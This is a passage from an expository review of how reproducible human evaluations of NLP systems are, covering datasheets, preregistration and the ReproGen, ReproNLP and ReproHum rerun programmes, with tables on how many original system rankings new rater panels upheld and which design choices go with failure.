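A datasheet can also be complete but unclear. Belz and colleagues found that authors often believed they had covered every point when their descriptions were too general to follow. Belz's team suggests asking an outsider to fill in the datasheet from the paper and seeing where that person gets stuck.

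Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public, time-stamped site before the experiment starts. Researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that supporters disagree on whether reviewers should assess the plan before the experiment. For human evaluations, *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) borrows questions from HEDS, such as what training raters receive and how researchers will process their responses. Such a plan would expose an exclusion rule invented after someone saw the ratings, but it would not help with coding errors such as a script that loads the wrong file.

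One study asked raters to type the scores for all the sentences in a text into a single cell, separated by commas. Thomson and colleagues learned that this led to errors because someone watched raters use the form and saw them enter, for example, two scores for three sentences. A short pilot with an observer could have revealed this before the original study began.

Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, propose that scripts written in advance should run almost the whole experiment, from selecting items to producing the tables. They demonstrated this on a plan for 90 raters and 3,240 judgements, using invented responses instead of real raters. The scripts correctly found no significant difference between the systems when scores were random, and found one when scores were generated to differ. Such a rehearsal can reveal a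 faulty analysis before any rater has seen an item. Whether automation reduces mistakes in real studies is still untested, and an error in the script would recur every time someone ran it.

The best evidence on any remedy concerns checklists, and it is not encouraging. In 2022 the ACL conferences introduced a checklist for authors, covering data, human annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper gave. Average scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, stepped up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. Scores for dataset-building levelled off at about the same time, so the growing number of model evaluations, which tend to score low, doesn't explain the slowdown. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023)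 analysed authors' answers to an older checklist but, as Thomson and colleagues observe, did not establish whether filling one in makes results more reproducible. Their own survey found no significant increase between 2022 and 2024 in the steps researchers take to make their work repeatable, although more were attempting to repeat research.

These sources describe no direct test of datasheets or preregistered plans. Such a test would assign some evaluations to use one and others to use neither, then rerun both groups.

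### Which studies get rerun

Teams mostly rerun evaluations whose authors replied to email and still had their files. Thomson and Belz examined 20 papers whose authors had provided material for the 2024 ReproNLP round. Even among these, only 12 came with the raters' responses, which researchers need for resampling and most significance tests. Only four of the 12 also came with scripts for turning the responses into results. None of the papers whose authors had excluded responses recorded how they had excluded them.

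Researchers who keep good records are probably also more careful when they run experiments. If so, reruns uphold a larger share of rankings than they would in a random sample of papers. Thomson and colleagues see no reason to assume that studies with unavailable materials have fewer flaws. The size of this bias is unknown, and it may be modest where chance is the main problem, since good records do not reduce the noise from a panel of only three raters. ReproHum's cost limit has the opposite effect because it excludes some of the largest studies, whose averages should be more stable, but it removed only six papers.

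The studies that could be rerun also cover a narrow range. Over 90% of the 116 papers involved English. Of the 28 experiments with cooperative authors, 26 collected subjective opinions of a text, and two measured its effect on something else, such as how well a reader then performed a task. Because ReproHum excluded studies with highly specialised raters, its reruns provide little evidence on whether a second panel of doctors would agree with the first about a system's medical advice.

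## Coordinated reruns and how many rankings held

In 2024 and 2025, laboratories working with ReproHum reported 22 reruns of published human evaluations. About three quarters of the original pairwise rankings held. Every ranking tested held in half of the reruns, and results in the rest ranged from small changes to a complete reversal.

### From ReproGen to ReproHum

*The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) found only two earlier papers that reran human evaluations of computer-written text. In one of them, Belz and Kow (2011) brought back the same groups of raters, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.87 or higher. Because the raters were the same, this is weak evidence of how different raters would have scored the texts.

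To collect more evidence, researchers organised ReproGen as a shared task, a public exercise in which several teams work on problems set by the organisers. Teams could rerun one of four selected evaluations or one of their own. Nine teams registered but only four finished, and the others mainly blamed the cost and the amount of work. Some authors were also uneasy about having their studies repeated. One worried that readers would see different results as a sign of misconduct. The organisers therefore recommend rerunning a study only with its authors' consent.

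A second ReproGen followed in 2022, with five submissions, one of which dealt only with automatic metrics. In 2023 the series became ReproNLP, and ReproHum's partner laboratories began to report their reruns there, with twelve taking part that year. *The Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP (ReproNLP) 2026* (Belz, Thomson and González Corbelle, 2026) presents a further edition, although Belz and colleagues had expected the 2025 one to be the last. The main count below covers the 2024 and 2025 editions, in which the laboratories followed the same rules.

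### The common procedure

ReproHum reruns individual experiments, each covering one quality criterion on one set of outputs, rather than a paper's whole evaluation. The plan is for two laboratories to rerun each experiment with the same outputs and instructions, each recruiting its own raters.

Before starting, a laboratory obtains approval from an ethics committee and completes the HEDS datasheet. It then runs the experiment exactly as the datasheet describes. If the original raters were paid, it sets the new raters' pay using the partners' shared procedure. It sends any questions to the project's coordinator, since the original authors have already handed over everything they have. Laboratories must not discuss their reruns with one another, because a team that knew another team's result might settle doubtful points in a way that made its own result match.

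*The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) reports unplanned differences in how laboratories ran the first round. They corrected the same bugs in different ways, used different rating forms and sometimes told raters that they were taking part in a reproduction. One rerun had 157 raters where the original had 34.

For the later rounds, the organisers stopped trying to recover every detail of the original experiments, because they thought an evaluation's results should hold despite small differences. Where a description was unclear, the laboratories drafted a solution and the project team chose one version for both laboratories to use. Two reruns of the same experiment should therefore resemble each other at least as closely as either resembles the original.

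### The count

*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) gives the results of 14 partner reruns, and the 2025 report by Belz and colleagues adds eight. The two reports together cover 15 experiments. The last two columns show how many of the original pairwise rankings each new panel upheld. A dash means the second laboratory had not yet reported.

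| Original study | Criterion | Raters (original / reruns) | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues 2022 | Preservation of meaning | unknown / 180, 180 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata 2021 | Preservation of meaning | unknown / 120, 120 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| August and colleagues 2022 | Fluency | 2 / 2, 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Bai and colleagues 2021 | Informativeness | 7 / 7 | 6 of 6 | – |
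| Shardlow and Nawaz 2019 | Ease of understanding | 98 / 40 | 6 of 6 | – |
| Yao and colleagues 2022 | Readability | 5 / 5 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Castro Ferreira and colleagues 2018 | Clarity | 60 / 60 | 12 of 15 | – |
| Kasner and Dušek 2022 | Number of redundancies | 2 / 2 | 11 of 15 | – |
| Feng and colleagues 2021 | Informativeness | 4 / 4, 4 | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Atanasova and colleagues 2020 | Coverage | 3 / 3, 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
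| Gabriel and colleagues 2022 | Social acceptability | unknown / 42 | 2 of 3 | – |
| Liu and colleagues 2021 | Fluency | unknown / 96, 90 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Gu and colleagues 2022 | Overall quality | 4 / 4, 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Reif and colleagues 2022 | Preservation of meaning | 6 / 6 | 6 of 15 | – |
| August and colleagues 2022 | Factual truth | 2 / 2 | 1 of 3 | – |

The organisers do not pool these results, so the totals here are this reference's own. The new panels upheld 116 of 154 rankings (75%), and in 11 of the 22 reruns they upheld every ranking. For factual truth, the count uses the stricter scoring, which requires both raters to object. With the looser scoring, the number upheld would fall to 115.

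In 14 of the 19 reruns with a clear winner, the system that won the original evaluation won again. There was no clear winner in the study by Liu and colleagues, where raters only compared one system with each of four others, or in the study by Kasner and Dušek, where three systems tied for first place.

Of the 38 lost rankings, 26 were reversals, in which the new panel put the two systems in the opposite order. These made up 17% of all the rankings. In the other 12, the two systems were tied in one study but not in the other. Kasner and Dušek, for example, counted repetitions in their own systems' outputs and found none for three of the six systems and one for a fourth. The new raters counted between 9 and 13 for each of these four. The four rankings lost in this rerun were all between these systems, while the two systems with many repetitions kept their places.

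Ties also explain the results for Liu and colleagues. Raters could choose either text as more fluent or call them equal, and the organisers took the most frequent answer as the ranking. In the original study, "equal" was the most frequent answer for two of the four comparisons. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce the results, and observed that their raters were more inclined to prefer one text. "Equal" made up 19% to 23% of answers in their rerun, compared with 33% to 40% in the original. Both new panels still confirmed the two comparisons in which the original raters had most often chosen the new system.

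Of the 31 rankings based on comparisons with human-written reference texts, 23 held (74%). This is almost the same share as for the rest, even though these comparisons should be the easiest to get right.

### How much weight the total can bear

Noise alone would uphold about half of the rankings, so 75% is midway between chance and certainty. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the original rankings were wrong, because the new panel may be the one that erred. Suppose that both panels come from the same rater pool, that ties don't occur, and that each panel finds the pool's true order of two systems with probability q. The panels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

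P = q² + (1 − q)²

A P of 0.75 then gives a q of about 0.85 if all rankings are equally hard. At the other extreme, if half the rankings are toss-ups and the other half are certain, P is also 0.75, but a panel is right 75% of the time on average. On these assumptions, a single panel gets between 75% and 85% of rankings right.

A few studies dominate the total because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Two systems make one pair, and seven make 21. The two reruns of Feng and colleagues' study contribute 42 of the 154 rankings, while those of Gu and colleagues' study contribute two. Four of the 15 experiments supply more than half of the rankings. Feng and colleagues' study and Reif and colleagues' study also account for 21 of the 38 losses.

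The weighting makes little difference. The average share upheld is 76% if every rerun counts equally and 75% if every experiment does. The small number of experiments, only 15, is a larger problem. Pairs from the same experiment are not independent, since a system that drops from first to last changes its ranking against every other system at once. Treating the experiments as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 89% for the average experiment. Even that interval is optimistic, because ReproHum could choose only among studies whose authors had replied and kept their files.

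### Results from the earlier rounds

The reports on the 2021 and 2023 rounds do not include P, but they list enough scores to calculate it for some studies. For 2023, they do so for three sets of results, in which the new panels upheld 89 of 124 rankings, or 72%. Chakrabarty and colleagues had asked whether story continuations were plausible, and 14 of 24 rankings held. Puduppully and Lapata had evaluated reports of basketball games in two ways. When raters chose between two reports, 42 of 60 rankings held. When raters counted the facts that the game data supported or contradicted, 33 of 40 held.

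The fact counts show that a ranking can hold even when the scores change greatly. Raters in the original study found an average of 0.07 contradicted facts in the human-written texts. The first new panel found 1.53, over twenty times as many, but still upheld 9 of the 10 rankings on that criterion. The original study also found that the authors' own system had significantly fewer contradicted facts than two rival systems. But one rerun found no significant difference from either rival, and the other confirmed the difference from only one of them.

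Results from 2021 are more mixed. In a rerun of Popović's evaluation of three translation systems, 10 of 12 rankings held. In a rerun of a study by Qader and colleagues, which compared seven sets of company descriptions on four criteria, only 45 of 84 (54%) held, barely better than chance. Each description had a single rating per criterion in both the original study and the rerun, so one person's opinion could shift a system's average considerably. The raters also differed. They were colleagues from the authors' laboratory in the original study and friends and acquaintances of the new team in the rerun.

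Mahamood's 2021 rerun compared two versions of a text that told students how they were progressing towards a postgraduate degree. One version used hedges to soften its statements. The original raters were 25 students, and the new ones were 11 of Mahamood's work colleagues. Native English speakers leaned towards the same version in both studies. The fluent non-native speakers were originally close to neutral, averaging 3.09 and 3.45 in two scenarios on a scale where 3 meant no preference. In the rerun they averaged 1.00 and 1.67, clearly sharing the native speakers' preference. Belz and colleagues point out that people who are not studying for a degree may react differently to such news and may not know the terms.

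The 2022 reruns mostly counted or labelled errors and did not rank systems. One is still informative because it is among the few that brought back the original raters. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2022) report in *The 2022 ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLG* that Huidrom and colleagues had two people relabel errors they had labelled for an earlier paper, then gave the same task to two new people. The average CV* against the original counts was 34 for the returning raters and 39 for the new ones, so the original pair came only slightly closer to their own earlier results. The comparison is not entirely fair to the original pair, because nobody had written down the labelling rules the first time.

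### Four studies in detail

Hosking and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers pairs of paraphrases and asked which better preserved the meaning of the original text. Each system received a score from −100 to +100, depending on how often raters preferred it.

| System | Original | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 36 | 37 | 23 |
| HRQ-VAE | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Latent BoW | −16 | −15 | −9 |
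| Separator | −24 | −30 | −18 |

Both reruns upheld all six rankings. The scores in the second are closer to zero, meaning its raters favoured the better systems less consistently. Even so, 180 raters and 450 items per system were enough to recover the order, including the 8-point gap between the last two systems. Hosking and Lapata's study from the year before had nearly the same design, and its two reruns also upheld every ranking.

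In August and colleagues' study of scientific definitions, two raters scored fluency from 1 to 4. The three systems averaged 3.71, 3.20 and 2.33 in the original study, 3.12, 2.57 and 2.28 in the first rerun, and 3.02, 2.40 and 1.81 in the second. Both new panels gave lower scores but ranked the systems in the same order. Panels of two people can therefore agree on a ranking, at least when the systems' scores are far apart.

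The rerun did not reproduce the original results on factual truth. The three systems had error rates of 16%, 33% and 67% in the original study and 57%, 51% and 54%, respectively, in the rerun. The most accurate system became the least accurate, but the new order means little because, even with 300 definitions per system, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The studies mainly disagree about whether the systems differ at all. Raters can tell that a sentence is awkward without knowing the subject, but checking a definition takes knowledge or research, though raters in both studies could look things up online. Two raters who are unusually strict, or unsure of the science, could raise a good system's error rate. With one rerun and two raters per study, these results can't show which panel was closer to the truth.

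Reif and colleagues had six raters judge how well a rewritten sentence preserved the original meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100.

| System | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90.3 | 45.8 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.8 | 73.3 |
| Augmented zero-shot | 86.5 | 65.1 |
| Dual RL | 85.3 | 68.2 |
| Human | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Zero-shot | 69.7 | 49.4 |

Nine of the 15 rankings did not hold. Four of these were between systems that originally scored within 1.5 points of one another, so a change of order is not surprising. The other five all involve the paraphrase system, which went from first to last. The new raters scored every system lower, but the paraphrase system's average fell by 44 points, while the others fell by 10 to 21. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The two groups of raters could have understood the question differently, or either study could contain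 a mistake. A second rerun, still not completed in 2025, may help to determine the cause.

In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, three raters ranked three explanations of a fact-checker's verdict on each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. One explanation was the human-written reference, and two models wrote the others. A lower average rank is better.

| Explanation | Original | First rerun | Second rerun |
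|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.48 | 1.62 | 2.18 |
| Model, second version | 1.68 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Model, first version | 1.89 | 2.05 | 1.93 |

Loakman and Lin (2024) ran the first of these reruns and confirmed all three rankings. The second laboratory, at Peking University, used the same number of raters and the same procedure but confirmed only the order of the two models. Its panel ranked the human reference last.

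The original column is in doubt. Both laboratories recalculated the averages from the original raters' responses, and their results matched neither the published figures nor each other. The panels also seem to have used the ranks differently. Without ties, the three averages would add up to 6. They add up to 5.05 in the original, 5.45 in the first rerun and 5.73 in the second, so the original raters must have tied explanations much more often.

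### When two reruns contradict each other

The fact-checking study would have looked perfectly reproducible if the project had commissioned only the first of these two reruns, and like a failure if it had commissioned only the second. The same is true of Gu and colleagues' comparison of two summarisers.

The two reruns of Feng and colleagues' study of meeting summaries differed more widely. Four raters scored summaries of ten meetings on a scale of 1 to 5. The human-written summaries averaged 4.70 in the original study and 4.60 in one rerun, far ahead of the six automatic systems both times. In the other rerun they averaged 2.40 and came third, and all seven averages were between 2.18 and 3.00. Among the automatic systems alone, that rerun's panel upheld 8 of the 15 pairwise rankings, about what chance would produce, while the other panel upheld 12.

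The sharpest contradiction came in the 2023 round, from two reruns of a study by Puduppully and Lapata. In the original, crowdworkers chose between basketball reports written by people, by three neural systems and by a simple program that filled in templates. The template program came last on grammar, coherence and conciseness. One rerun produced similar results, and 28 of 30 rankings held. In the other, the template program came first on all three criteria, and only 14 of 30 rankings held. The template program was involved in 12 of the 16 rankings that did not hold. Neither the laboratory nor Belz and Thomson could explain the difference.

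Some contradictions may come from clerical errors. Lux and Vu had listeners compare a new method of producing German speech with a baseline, using two speech systems, FastSpeech and Tacotron. The scores in one rerun did not correlate with the original scores. When the organisers swapped the system names in the rerun, the correlation rose to 0.99. Someone had probably mixed up the audio files, but the organisers could not establish where, or which scores belonged to which system. Even after the swap, the other rerun disagreed with the original about whether the new method improved FastSpeech.

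When two independent laboratories rerun the same study, their results can also help show whether the original is less trustworthy than the reruns. The original authors may have made mistakes or handled the ratings in a way that favoured their own system. If such problems were the main reason rankings failed to hold, the two laboratories should agree with each other more often than with the original.

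Seven experiments in the 2024 and 2025 reports have two reruns each. The reruns agreed with the original on 69 of 88 rankings (78%) and with each other on 30 of 44 (68%). The lower agreement between reruns comes almost entirely from Feng and colleagues' study. Without it, the reruns agreed with the original on 39 of 46 rankings (85%) and with each other on 19 of 23 (83%).

One study can have this effect because an unusual panel affects different comparisons depending on whether it rated the original or a rerun. If the panel in one of the two reruns is unusual, it spoils half of the comparisons with the original and every comparison between the reruns. An unusual panel in the original spoils all the comparisons with the original but doesn't affect those between the reruns.

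Counting how often each panel was outvoted is therefore clearer. The seven experiments contain 44 pairs of systems, each judged by three panels. All three panels agreed on 28 pairs, and all three gave different answers on one. On the other 15, two panels agreed against the third. The original panel was outvoted twice and a rerun panel 13 times. If originals and reruns were equally reliable, the original would be outvoted about five times.

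This gives no sign that originals are worse, but it is not good evidence that they are better, because a single rerun of Feng and colleagues' study accounts for 8 of the 13. The 2023 results were similar. Reruns agreed with the original on 72% of rankings and with each other on 56% (35 of 62), though the laboratories in that round had also departed from the procedure in different ways.

This comparison cannot detect some mistakes. All three panels judged the same outputs, so if the original authors had attached the wrong system's name to a set of texts before sharing them, each panel would have repeated the error and the rankings could still have matched. The comparison also provides no evidence about authors who never replied. But for the studies that ReproHum could rerun, mistakes by the original authors would not explain most of the disagreement, since new panels with the same instructions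 disagreed with each other at least as often.

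## Design choices that go with failure

New panels reproduce some evaluations much better than others, even when they follow the same instructions. To find out why, Belz and colleagues listed 26 experiments that laboratories reran between 2023 and 2025, along with each experiment's CV* and several of its design properties.

### The comparison of 26 experiments

Original and repeat scores tended to be closer in experiments with more raters. Of the 14 experiments with seven or more raters, 13 had a CV* under 23. Only four of the 12 with fewer raters did, and three of those four came from a single study, Lin et al. (2022), which evaluated summaries of Chinese customer-service conversations.

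| Design | Experiments | Average CV* | Median CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more raters | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Fewer than seven raters | 12 | 37 | 28 |
| Three or fewer possible answers | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| More than three possible answers | 9 | 44 | 27 |
| Relative rating | 11 | 16.35 | 20 |
| Direct rating | 10 | 23.06 | 18 |
| Counting | 3 | 82 | 85 |

Belz and colleagues give the averages for relative and direct rating, and the other figures are calculated from their list. Panel size means the size of the smallest known panel for each experiment. The last three rows exclude two experiments in which raters labelled story continuations as plausible or implausible.

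Experiments with few possible answers also had closer scores. Seven of the nine experiments with a CV* under 11 offered three or fewer answers, but so did 17 of the 26 overall, including the yes-or-no question about factual truth that had a CV* of 59.

Counting tasks were the least reproducible. The CV* was 150 for counts of repetitions in computer-written texts and, in basketball reports, 85 for counts of facts that the game data contradicted. When the same raters counted facts that the data supported, the CV* was only 12. Belz and Thomson attribute the difference to supported facts being far more common, which makes the counts more stable.

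In 2024, Belz and Thomson also observed that demanding judgements reproduce worse than simple ones. Judgements of whether a short summary captured a long meeting had a CV* of 56, compared with 3 for judgements of whether a short text was clear. The comparison doesn't include a difficulty score for each experiment, so nobody can check this pattern by counting, and it is easy to call a task demanding once its results have failed to reproduce. When ReproHum first selected its studies, three researchers assessed difficulty by discussion because they thought no set of rules could cover every case.

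A rerun of the storybook study is a cleaner test because one team repeated all three of its quality criteria on the same systems. The average CV* was 5 for readability, 14 for the relevance of the question and 23 for the relevance of the answer. Relevance is presumably harder to judge because raters have to consult the story. However, when a different team reran the readability evaluation a year later, the CV* was 26, so changing the raters made at least as much difference as changing the criterion.

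### Three experiments on preserved meaning

Belz and colleagues draw attention to three experiments in which raters judged whether a rewritten text kept its original meaning.

| | Hosking and colleagues 2022 | Hosking and Lapata 2021 | Reif and colleagues 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of rating | Choice between two texts | Choice between two texts | Slider from 0 to 100 |
| Raters in each rerun | 180 | 120 | 6 |
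| Items per system | 450 | 300 | 50 |
| CV* | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Rankings upheld | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 15 |

The two experiments with relative rating were stable and the one with direct rating was not. But the two stable experiments also had at least twenty times as many raters and six times as many items, and Hosking and Lapata worked on both.

The rater pool also changed in the third experiment. The six original raters were professionals who first practised on ten examples and could ask questions about the instructions, while the new ones were crowdworkers with no practice session (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025, *ReproHum #0669-08*). The systems had rewritten sentences to sound more positive, so raters had to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same while ignoring the change of tone. Onderková and colleagues find this task counterintuitive and suspect that the lack of a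 practice session affected the results. Agreement among the new raters was very low, with an alpha of 0.10. The paper also suggests that people may have come to expect more of AI since the original raters did the task in 2021. Any of these differences, rather than the slider, could explain the result.

### Rankings instead of scores

The 22 partner reruns from 2024 and 2025 show a similar pattern, by this reference's own count of upheld rankings. New panels upheld 54 of 62 rankings (87%) in experiments with seven or more raters, and 62 of 92 (67%) in those with fewer. They upheld 45 of 52 (87%) with relative rating and 60 of 87 (69%) with direct rating. They also upheld 11 of the other 15 rankings, which came from the only experiment that used counting.

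The relative experiments mostly had large panels, so it helps to separate the two factors.

| | Seven or more raters | Fewer than seven |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rating | 40 of 44 (91%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Direct rating | 14 of 18 (78%) | 46 of 69 (67%) |

With few raters, relative rating does no better than direct rating, so asking people to compare texts doesn't seem to make up for a small panel. However, the eight rankings come from only two experiments, each rerun twice. The first reruns upheld all four of their rankings, while the second reruns upheld one of four.

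Relative rating's apparent advantage in large panels depends on the two paraphrase studies that Hosking and Lapata worked on, which supply 24 of its 44 rankings. Of the other 20, 16 (80%) were upheld, about the same rate as for direct rating.

The four remaining losses all come from Liu and colleagues' fluency study, even though each rerun had at least 90 raters. Dinkar and colleagues, who carried out one of the reruns, also collected ratings from a broader group of people, from the same people at different times, and with a changed definition of fluency. They concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task may have been ambiguous. Having many raters helps little if each item gets few ratings or raters understand the question differently.

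The difference between large and small panels is also fragile. If each experiment counts equally, the averages are 85% for large panels and 67% for small ones, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in seven. The result also depends on the cutoff between small and large. ReproHum's original plan defined a small panel as one to five raters. Under that definition, Reif and colleagues' six-rater study counts as a large panel, and that one change removes most of the difference, leaving shares of 60 of 77 (78%) for large panels and 56 of 77 (73%) for small ones.

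Results from the 2023 round weaken it further. Puduppully and Lapata's two evaluations of basketball reports each had more than a hundred raters in the original study, and new panels upheld 75 of 100 rankings. Including these with the other large panels lowers the share of rankings upheld from 87% to 80%, though the laboratories followed a less uniform procedure that year.

Better evidence about the effect of panel size comes from comparing two reruns of the same experiment, because both use the same outputs and question. Of the seven experiments with two reruns, three had large panels, and in each of these both reruns upheld the same number of rankings. In three of the four with small panels, one rerun upheld more than the other. One would expect this if the choice of raters matters more in small panels, but seven experiments are very few. Studies with large panels can also be unreliable,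 as the two contradictory reruns of Puduppully and Lapata's pairwise comparisons show.

### Patterns found after the fact

Belz and colleagues list six properties of each experiment, and with only 26 experiments, some of these properties will correlate with CV* by chance. The patterns have also changed from year to year. In the 2022 round, scores tended to be further apart when raters judged a text's content alone or compared it with the system's input, but in 2025 the two most reproducible experiments had raters do both. In 2023, Belz and Thomson saw signs that a rerun came closer to the original when it used the same number of raters, whereas later reports emphasise larger panels.

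The links between failure and both panel size and difficulty are more credible than those for the other properties, because ReproHum chose to study these two before any of the reruns. The researchers had not planned to test the number of possible answers or the choice between relative and direct rating. The number of answers also does little to predict whether a ranking will hold up. New panels upheld 42 of 52 rankings (81%) with three or fewer possible answers and 74 of 102 (73%) with more, but without the two paraphrase studies the first figure falls to 18 of 28 (64%).

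The averages for relative and direct rating also combine CV* values from two studies with values from three, although Belz and colleagues say the two kinds of value are not directly comparable. Among experiments with two reruns, the averages are nearly equal, at 19 for relative rating and 20 for direct. Almost all of the difference comes from the experiments with one rerun, only two of which used relative rating. The CV* of 15 for Lux and Vu's speech study also assumes that someone accidentally swapped two systems' names. Without that correction it is 41, which would make the study a second exception among the large panels and raise the relative average to about 19.

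CV* also exaggerates how badly counts reproduce. If a system's count is zero in one of two studies, its CV* is the maximum, about 199, whatever the other count is. Three of the six systems in the repetition study had this value. The new raters also found about twice as many repetitions in the two worst systems, so zeros don't explain all of the failure. In the basketball reports, new panels upheld 17 of 20 rankings for contradicted facts, one more than for supported facts, even though the CV* for contradicted facts was seven times as high.

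Scores can also change little between runs while the ranking of systems changes a lot. Lin and colleagues' study had only three raters but a CV* of 10 or less on all three criteria, making it the main exception to the pattern for panel size. Yet for the fluency of summaries of what the customer-service agent said, the original scores had a correlation of −0.73 with those from one rerun. The systems' scores were so close together that small changes largely reversed their order.

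### Close scores and wide gaps

A simpler explanation for lost rankings is that the original scores were too close. In *ReproHum #0124-03*, Mahamood (2024) reran an evaluation in which Castro Ferreira and colleagues had 60 raters score the clarity of texts from five systems, along with the original texts, on a scale from 1 to 7. All six original averages were between 4.90 and 5.42. In the rerun, also with 60 raters, no average moved by more than 0.29 points, but three of the 15 pairwise rankings were lost, where the original gaps were 0.03, 0.13 and 0.29 points. As Mahamood notes, the main claims survived. The three neural systems still scored above the two simpler ones and below the original texts.

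The same check works for 131 of the 154 rankings if each original gap is expressed as a percentage of the scale's length. This leaves out the repetition counts, which have no upper limit, and Liu and colleagues' study, where the most frequent answer decided the ranking. New panels upheld 76 of the 88 rankings (86%) with a gap of more than 5%, but only 25 of the 43 (58%) with a smaller gap.

| Original gap | Seven or more raters | Fewer than seven |
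|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of the scale | 35 of 35 | 41 of 53 (77%) |
| 5% or less | 15 of 19 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Both factors seem to matter. The 5% line is arbitrary, but a 10% line gives the same pattern. If the six-rater study by Reif and colleagues is counted among the larger panels, those panels lose their advantage for close scores but keep it for wide gaps, at 39 of 40 against 37 of 48.

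Reif and colleagues' results mostly fit the explanation. Eight of the nine rankings that did not hold had original gaps of five points or less on the 100-point scale, and four of the five wider gaps held. The exception was the paraphrase system, which lost a 21-point lead over the weakest system. August and colleagues' results on factual truth fit much worse. The best system originally led the worst by 51 points but came out behind it in the rerun.

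A wide gap can therefore mislead when it comes from only a few raters, since one strict rater can change it greatly. All 12 lost rankings with wide gaps came from experiments with six raters or fewer. Larger panels lost no such rankings, but this does not guarantee that they never will. In the 2023 round, the rerun that favoured Puduppully and Lapata's template program reversed a 100-point gap in grammar between the program and the human-written reports, on a scale from −100 to 100.

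Larger gaps between systems may also explain some of relative rating's apparent advantage. Only 6 of its 44 rankings in this check had a gap of 5% or less, compared with 37 of 87 for direct rating. Having to choose may make raters notice differences they would ignore on a slider, which would be a real benefit of relative rating. Or the systems in these studies may have differed more. To separate these explanations, people would have to rate the same outputs both ways.

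With direct ratings, researchers can limit the effect of strict raters by rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* recommends this only weakly, because rescaling helped most in designs that the paper otherwise advises against. A strict rater affects the ranking less when every rater scores all the systems, because the low scores then reduce every system's average.

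### What the balanced design was meant to settle

ReproHum's organisers foresaw that features would be hard to separate in a collection of individual reruns. Belz and colleagues argued in 2023 that measuring the effect of a feature, or how two features interact, requires equal numbers of reruns with and without it. They chose three features that earlier work suggested might matter:

- the number of raters, either up to five or more than five
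- the difficulty of the judgement, at three levels
- whether raters had training, relevant expertise, both or neither, which also gave three levels

The three features have 18 possible combinations. The team could not fill them all because it had full details of only 20 experiments, many of them alike. Instead, it selected six experiments in which panel size was balanced against difficulty and, separately, against training and expertise. This meant that large panels could not appear to do better merely because they tended to get easy questions. Six experiments were still too few to test all three features together. The team did not include the choice between relative and direct rating as a feature, and 20 of the 28 experiments whose authors cooperated used direct rating.

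After finding flaws in the selected studies, the organisers planned a somewhat larger set with fewer levels for each feature. The 2024 and 2025 reruns belong to this second set. Belz and Thomson wrote in 2024 that the complete results would allow a firmer estimate of each feature's effect, but when the 2025 report appeared, 8 of the 15 experiments still had only one rerun.

Even with complete results, the evaluations being compared would differ in many other ways. Researchers often choose a small panel because the task needs expertise or takes a long time, and balancing three features does not remove every such difference. ReproHum's original plan included later rounds that would have tested a design choice more directly, for example by replacing a seven-point scale with a five-point one in the same experiment.

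## The same texts judged by different panels, human and machine

The experiments that ReproHum repeated differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the raters. Some studies come closer to doing so by keeping the texts and the question fixed and changing the people who judge. Others have LLMs judge the same texts, partly to decide which of two conflicting panels to believe.

### Ten raters and one fluency question

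*ReproHum: #0033-03* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2024) is one of two reruns of August and colleagues' fluency study. Two PhD students scored 300 scientific definitions on a four-point scale, and the eight members of the research team then scored the same definitions. Two members rated all 300, and the other six rated 120 each.

Spearman's correlation between any two of the ten raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.84. The rater who agreed least with the others was one of the two students in the official rerun. This student accidentally rated 90 definitions twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.85, while the student's correlation with the other raters was never above 0.71. The student was apparently applying a different standard consistently rather than rating at random.

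Ten raters make 45 possible pairs, but only four people scored everything, and the paper compares just two pairs: the students and the two authors. *ReproHum #0033-3* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which reports the other laboratory's rerun, provides another pair.

| System | Original pair | Two students | Two authors | Li and colleagues' pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues' own | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.62 | 3.02 |
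| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 1.81 |

All four pairs ranked the systems in the same order, and each found that August and colleagues' system was significantly more fluent than both rivals. Its lead over GeDi ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 points.

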